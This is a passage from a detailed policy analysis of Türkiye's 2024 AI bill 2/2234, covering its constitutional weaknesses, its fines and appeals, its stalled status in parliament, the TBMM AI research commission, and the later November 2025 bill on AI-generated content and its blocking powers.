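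This precedent counts against the bill. Law No. 1705 specified its aims, the kinds of goods, the stages of trade from import to storage, and the ministry in charge, yet the Court still found that it lacked an adequate framework. For prohibited AI, the bill gives none of these details except the general aims in Article 1. If a ministry issued a list of banned applications under the bill, that list alone would define the offence.

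The outcome is uncertain because the Court has not been consistent. Çadak discusses a 2017 decision that upheld prison terms of three months to a year for people who disobey a governor's public-order measures. Parliament had left the content of those measures to the governor, and the Court accepted this even for a crime. But the provision did specify who would issue the measures and what kind of emergency would justify them, and it required the governor to announce them properly. A defender of the AI bill could cite the decision as a sign of the Court's tolerance, but would still have to find comparable details in Article 6.

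A presidential decree could not create the bans, because the constitution bars such decrees from regulating personal rights, and Article 38 is in the chapter on those rights. A decree could probably still give a ministry responsibility for AI.

Parliament could fix this fairly simply by prohibiting, for example, social scoring by public bodies and leaving a regulator to define the technical terms. The EU also puts its bans in the law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported in May 2026 that negotiators had agreed to ban "nudifier" apps by amending the Act. A later Turkish bill, from November 2025, also ties its fine to a specific act. According to Mondaq's *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems in Türkiye*, the fine for failing to label a deepfake would be between 500,000 and 5 million lira.

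### The two lower levels

The fine for breach of obligations is more likely to be upheld, because the bill contains obligations. The strongest case would be against a company that had put a system into use without any risk assessment. The company could object that Article 4 doesn't assign the assessment to anyone, but Article 5 obliges every operator to comply. A fine for failing to register a high-risk system would first need a regulation defining "high-risk". The Court might accept such a regulation, since the law itself would contain the duty to register and the general idea of risk. A fine for "unfair outcomes" would be much harder to defend, except where other Turkish law already defines the unfairness, as it does for discrimination.

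Article 5 also requires operators to comply with "related regulations". If a regulation added wholly new duties, a fine for breaching it would closely resemble the fine the Court annulled in 2024.

False information is the easiest of the three to recognise, but the bill doesn't specify who must have received it. The EU Act, by contrast, punishes incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests from authorities or notified bodies. White & Case points out that the bill neither defines false information nor appoints an authority to identify it. A false statement in a registration file would probably qualify once a register existed. Read literally, the clause could also cover a chatbot's wrong answers to its users, which would expose almost every provider of a language model to a fine, though a court would be unlikely to interpret it that broadly.

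### Who would impose a fine, and where a company could appeal

The bill doesn't specify who may impose the fines. Under Article 22 of the Misdemeanours Law, included in the interior ministry's extract (İçişleri Bakanlığı, *5326 Sayılı Kabahatler Kanunu*), the head of the relevant public institution may impose a fine if the law doesn't specify who can. But it is unclear which institution is relevant for the Ankara hospital's tumour software, and a fine from the wrong authority could be challenged on that ground alone.

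Under Article 17 of the Misdemeanours Law, whoever chose the amount of a fine within a range would have to consider the gravity of the wrong and the offender's fault and economic situation. The EU Act lists more factors, including the number of people affected, cooperation with the authorities and fines already imposed for the same conduct.

The same law governs appeals, because its rules on remedies apply wherever another law has none. A company would have about two weeks to challenge the fine before a criminal judgeship of peace (*sulh ceza hâkimliği*), a single-judge court that also handles arrests and search warrants. If the authority had made another administrative decision in the same act, such as refusing registration, an administrative court would hear the whole dispute. The judgeship is an odd court to decide whether a diagnostic model was properly tested, especially when the fine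 could reach 60 million lira (3% of turnover) for a company with a turnover of 2 billion. Parliament had just moved appeals against data protection fines from these judges to the administrative courts, with effect from 1 June 2024, but the AI bill has no similar clause.

A judge of peace can't annul a law but can refer it to the Constitutional Court, as the judge in Bolu did. The court decided another such case in February, after judges in Kırıkkale and Sandıklı questioned a rule that multiplies fines on private schools for repeat offences (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2026). The first company fined for a "prohibited application" would almost certainly ask for a referral too.

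## How far the bill has got and what has overtaken it

The TBMM shows no sign of passing the bill, and no court will rule on these fines unless the bill passes. In the nearly two and a half years since June 2024, deputies have spent four months studying AI in a research commission and have submitted several newer AI bills.

### How to read a Turkish bill's status

A bill that becomes law goes through four stages:

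1. **Referral.** The speaker sends the bill to a main committee (*esas komisyon*) and often to secondary committees (*tali komisyon*), which may only give an opinion.
2. **Committee report.** The main committee may accept, amend or reject the bill, or merge it with related ones. It then reports to the plenary, the full assembly.
3. **Plenary debate.** Deputies debate the bill in general and then article by article, and vote on the whole text.
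4. **Publication.** The president has 15 days to publish the law in the Official Gazette or send it back. Parliament can insist on its text with 301 of its 600 votes.

Most members' bills stop before the second stage. Under Article 37 of the TBMM's rules of procedure, a committee should finish its work within 45 days of referral. If it doesn't, the only consequence is that the sponsor may ask the plenary to put the bill directly on its agenda. The plenary decides by a show of hands after a few five-minute speeches, and the majority usually votes no. Opposition deputies use these motions mainly to get a subject discussed. Even a successful motion only adds the bill to a long list, from which the majority chooses what to debate.

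Unfinished bills lapse when the parliamentary term ends. The next election is due by May 2028 and could come earlier. A deputy in the new parliament could resubmit the text, but it would get a new number and start again from referral.

### Where bill 2/2234 stands

In early December 2026 the bill was still pending, with no sign that a committee had discussed it or the plenary had debated it. Digital Policy Alert lists only one event, the bill's submission on 24 June 2024, and gives its status as "under deliberation". Because the tracker dates that status to the day of submission, it is probably a standard label for any bill that has been neither passed nor rejected. "Under review" in Werner's March 2026 update may also mean only that the bill was pending.

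The committee responsible for the bill is unconfirmed. It is probably the Committee on Industry, Trade, Energy, Natural Resources, Information and Technology, because the speaker made it the main committee for Türkkan's AI bill in June 2026. The stamp on that bill also lists the health, family and labour committee as secondary, which fits the bill's focus on jobs and social security. Bill 2/2234 could have a different secondary committee, or none. The TBMM's page for Bill 2/2234 should show which committees were assigned.

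The 45 days ran out in August 2024, or by mid-November if the summer recess doesn't count. The sponsor has therefore had about two years to ask for a plenary vote, but there is no report of such a request.

The AI bill is competing with many others. Judging by the bill numbers, members submitted roughly 1,500 bills in the two years between it (2/2234) and Türkkan's bill (2/3744). Cerit (2026), in *TBMM'de 28. Dönem 4. Yasama Yılı bilançosu*, counts 21 laws and 15 international agreements that the plenary approved between 1 October 2025 and early August 2026. A bill without the majority's support could easily remain pending for the whole term.

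The bill could still appear in a committee report if the governing party's deputies submitted their own AI bill and the committee merged the two. The report would then include the number 2/2234 even if none of the older bill's wording survived, so a headline about parliament taking up the 2024 bill would not necessarily mean that its text was advancing.

### The research commission

Parliament's main work on AI took place in a research commission, a temporary committee that gathers information. It can recommend a law but cannot pass one or send one to the plenary. Parliament set up this commission in response to six motions and asked it to study AI's benefits, its risks and the legal framework AI needs. Fatih Dönmez, an AK Party deputy and former energy minister, chaired it.

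The commission elected its officers on 14 January 2025 and held its first working meeting on 28 January. According to the TBMM minutes, deputies discussed the timetable and which witnesses to call, proposing dozens of academics, ministries and associations. Hasan Öztürk, a deputy and computer engineer, doubted that the remaining three and a half months would be enough.

The 8 April session on law was the most important meeting for bill 2/2234. At it, Osman Gazi Güçlütürk, a technology lawyer at Galatasaray University and one of the commission's rapporteurs, compared a very short bill from a single deputy to a weak copy of a summary of the EU AI Act. He said that foreign observers had taken it for Türkiye's first AI bill, and that Turkish experts had had to explain abroad that no parliamentary initiative or organised drafting work lay behind it.

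The TBMM minutes of the session don't include the bill's number, but the description fits 2/2234 and no other known bill of the time. The remark is the clearest evidence so far that the bill was one member's project. It is also consistent with the 1.5% fine, which suggests that the drafter worked from a summary. Güçlütürk, who has written a book on the EU Act and argued for a different approach to legislation, is not a neutral witness but had no obvious reason to misdescribe where the bill came from.

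### What the commission heard about a framework law

Güçlütürk, the rapporteur, argued more broadly that Türkiye should not pass an AI law merely to have one. It should first identify a problem, check whether existing law already solves it, and only then choose between a statute and a regulation. An article forbidding AI to discriminate would add little, because Turkish law already forbids discrimination. If a diagnostic device is faulty, a court can already apply product safety law, the medical device rules and the rules on the doctor's own liability. This reasoning weakens the case for much of Article 3 of the bill, although existing law would not provide the bill's register or its conformity assessments.

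Güçlütürk nevertheless thought that Türkiye would have to adopt something like the EU Act for trade reasons. Türkiye is in a customs union with the EU, so goods that enter one market can generally move to the other. Güçlütürk described the Act as essentially a product safety law. If Türkiye had no equivalent by 2 August 2026, products containing AI could have trouble crossing the border and Türkiye could breach its customs union obligations. The Digital Transformation Office and the industry ministry were already working on the question.

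The trade argument is strong for cars and medical devices. It is weaker for software that banks use to score borrowers, because the customs union does not cover services. The deadline for high-risk products has also moved to August 2028. Trade may therefore justify a Turkish law on AI in goods within the next two years, but it doesn't require a general law like 2/2234.

Dönmez, the chair, was also cautious and did not personally favour regulating technological products by statute. Dönmez accepted that AI was not an ordinary product, but suggested that ministries might be able to adopt the EU rules without parliament. Güçlütürk disagreed, because the Act bans some systems outright, which goes beyond the ministries' usual powers over product safety. The constitutional problem with the bill's fine for "prohibited" AI also suggests that parliament would have to write the bans.

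The Justice Ministry's head of information technology, Servet Gül, told the same session that Türkiye did need rules. Gül suggested a general framework, perhaps based on ethical principles, and a review of other laws as AI came into use. Mehmet Ali Çelebi, a deputy, asked whether Türkiye should follow the stricter European model or the looser American one. Gül answered Çelebi's other questions but not that one.

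At the April session the commission also voted unanimously to extend its three-month term by a month, the extra time its rules allow. It held its thirteenth and last meeting on 13 May 2025, a day before the extension ran out, and the TBMM minutes record members' views on what the report should contain. Güçlütürk, who wrote the harshest public comment on the bill, had a large part in writing parliament's report, because Dönmez had already asked Güçlütürk to edit its legal chapter and main section.

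### The commission's report and its critics

The report contains 100 recommendations. Number 27 includes a Turkish Artificial Intelligence Law, certification and a "trustworthy AI" mark. The executive summary mentions two AI laws in preparation. The commission probably meant new texts, since parliament had already received the bill in 2024. The commission also proposed a Turkish AI Institution, a Digital Talent Office and an AI-supported national crisis and disaster centre.

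These details come from a response that the Union of Chambers of Turkish Engineers and Architects published on 1 April 2026. TMMOB (2026), as the union is known, is a professional body with a basis in the constitution. Its criticism is of the commission's report, not of bill 2/2234. The main points on regulation are:

- **The institution's powers.** The commission did not specify what the new institution could do or how it could sanction other bodies. It also left open which ministries would be responsible under the planned law.
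- **Too many bodies.** TMMOB would prefer a single institution with specialised units to the many new offices in the report.
- **Trade.** The report contains no position on foreign AI products entering Türkiye, and TMMOB wants an analysis of the barriers that Turkish exporters, such as carmakers, could face in the EU.
- **Evidence.** The commission set new goals without first measuring how far Türkiye had met the old ones. TMMOB also asked for the data behind a forecast that generative AI could add 2 to 2.5 trillion lira a year to the economy within ten years.

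The trade point is surprising, because Güçlütürk had explained it to the commission a year earlier. The objection about powers is the most serious for anyone hoping that the new institution would solve the problem of the bill's unnamed "supervisory authorities", because a coordinating office without the power to inspect or fine would do almost nothing to solve it.

TMMOB also has an interest of its own, because it wants the planned law to make it an independent auditor of AI products, with a role in setting standards and checking datasets. Engineers should clearly help check AI that controls machinery or buildings, but it is less clear why their professional body should approve every kind of AI system, including those that banks or courts use.

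Dönmez returned to the recommendations in a written statement on 15 September 2026. Haberler's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026) reports that they included a National AI Security Strategy and a Türkiye AI Institution (*Türkiye Yapay Zeka Kurumu*) to coordinate the work. The institution appears to be the one in the commission's report under a slightly different name.

*TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*, from the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, quotes Dönmez's argument that safety is no longer a theoretical question because AI agents can now act with little human supervision. He argued that Türkiye's capacity to supervise AI must therefore grow as fast as the technology, and presented this as a way to guide AI, not slow it down. Güçlütürk had told the commission that a specialised authority might be useful in the long run,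 but opposed creating an AI ministry because AI involves every ministry's work and Türkiye lacks the staff.

The statement carries political weight because it came from a former minister in the governing party. But it was not a bill, and a regulator would need a law authorizing it to fine companies.

### The November 2025 bill

The most detailed AI bill since 2/2234 takes a different approach. Bill 2/3358, which reached the TBMM on 7 November 2025, would not create a separate AI law. Its 11 articles would add AI rules to existing ones, mostly to control what people make and publish with AI. Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content*, a law firm's note, lists changes to five laws:

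| Law | What the bill would add |
|---|---|
| Internet Law (No. 5651) | A definition of AI, blocking of harmful AI content within six hours, and a compulsory label on deepfakes |
| Penal Code (No. 5237) | Liability as the main offender for anyone who directs an AI system to commit the crime of insult, and greater liability for a developer whose design or training made this easier |
| Personal Data Protection Law (No. 6698) | Rules on training data, under which the use of a discriminatory dataset is a breach of data security |
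| Electronic Communications Law (No. 5809) | Emergency blocking powers for the telecoms regulator, with fines of up to 10 million lira for non-compliance |
| Cybersecurity Law (No. 7545) | Duties to make training data auditable, verify content, reduce false outputs, test security and provide human review of high-risk uses, with fines of up to 5 million lira and possible suspension of operations |

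The names of the November bill's sponsors are unconfirmed, as with the 2024 bill, so neither can safely be called a government text. CBC Law's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill of Law Is on the Agenda* describes a bill with nearly the same title but dates it 23 July 2025. That may be a separate proposal, so the number 2/3358 is the safest way to identify the November bill.

The other bill's definition of AI is closer to the EU's than 2/2234's is. It covers software, models and algorithms that process data with little or no human intervention and produce outputs, decisions, recommendations or actions with some autonomy. Unlike 2/2234, it does not compare AI with human thought. But the methods it lists include "algorithms" as well as machine learning, and every computer program uses an algorithm, so a payroll program that applies an accountant's rules could still count as AI. If parliament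 passed both bills unchanged, Turkish law would have two definitions of AI.

In other respects the November bill would be easier to enforce, because its fine for unlabelled deepfakes is clearer than any fine in Bill 2/2234. An existing regulator, the Information and Communication Technologies Authority (BTK), would impose the fine, and the text specifies the label companies must add, "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

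### The blocking powers

The more controversial parts of the bill concern content removal. Under its changes to the Internet Law, content providers and AI developers would share responsibility for having AI content blocked within six hours if it violated personal rights or threatened public security. Developers could find this hard because the company behind an image model may have no control over the website where a user posts a picture and, if the model is open, may not even know the picture exists.

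BTK could also issue emergency blocking orders against AI content that threatened public order or election security. The argument for this power is strongest for deepfakes, because a fabricated recording of a candidate can reach millions of people on the eve of a vote, before a court could hear a case. In a passage that TMMOB quotes, the research commission also warned that realistic fakes could be used to interfere in elections or provoke unrest.

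But a wrongful block does its harm just as quickly. If BTK took down a genuine recording or an obvious parody two days before an election, a successful appeal the following week would be little use. Lawyers have objected that the bill does not define "political manipulation". The term might cover only fakes that make a candidate appear to say something they never said, or it could also include satire and campaign advertisements with AI-generated backgrounds. The president appoints BTK's head, so the body choosing between those readings during a campaign would not be politically neutral.

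The Constitutional Court has already limited blocking on one of these grounds, the violation of personal rights. In a decision published in January 2024, it annulled the Internet Law's procedure for blocking such content because the procedure lacked adequate safeguards for free expression. A six-hour rule for AI content would probably face the same challenge unless parliament added such safeguards.

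Free-expression groups and bar associations had raised similar concerns about earlier content rules. The Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), which counts blocked websites, has long criticised blocking under the Internet Law. Bar associations opposed the crime of spreading misleading information, which parliament added to the Penal Code in 2022, partly because its wording was vague. Those objections were to laws in force or then before parliament, but they apply equally to the November bill's undefined terms.

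None of these bodies, nor TMMOB, appears to have commented publicly on bill 2/2234. Their apparent silence is understandable, since a bill with no blocking powers and little chance of passing gives campaigners less to worry about. The known criticism of the bill comes from law firms, academics and Güçlütürk.

### Other bills and the position in late 2026

In 2025, Halil Öztürk, a deputy from the MHP, the AK Party's nationalist ally, also proposed a bill on the misuse of AI. Türkkan's bill of June 2026 would set up a fund for retraining and social security, paid for partly by firms that cut at least 20% of their staff after investing in AI or automation. Its rationale is that Türkiye's social security system depends on workers' contributions and will need other income if machines replace workers.

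No government framework law on AI appears to have reached parliament by early December 2026. A search for the Turkish term *çerçeve yasa* ("framework law") can turn up a different law with that nickname, which parliament passed in August by 468 votes to 88. That law is part of the "Terror-free Türkiye" process and is not about AI (Haberler, *TBMM'de 'Çerçeve Yasa' Kabul Edildi*, 2026).

The government's recent statements have been about international rules. DHA's *Bakan Kacır* reports that in November the industry and technology minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said Türkiye wanted to help shape a global AI framework based on human responsibility, safety and the participation of all nations. He did not announce a Turkish law, though a global framework could eventually lead to one.

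Parliament had other digital legislation before it that month. Anadolu Ajansı's *TBMM'de dijital konaklama ve yenilenebilir enerji düzenlemeleri ele alınacak* lists a renewable energy bill and a bill on foreign accommodation platforms for the week of 24 November. The platforms would need a two-year ministry permit costing 5 million lira, and the fee would rise each year by the official revaluation rate. Those operating without a permit could have their sites blocked.
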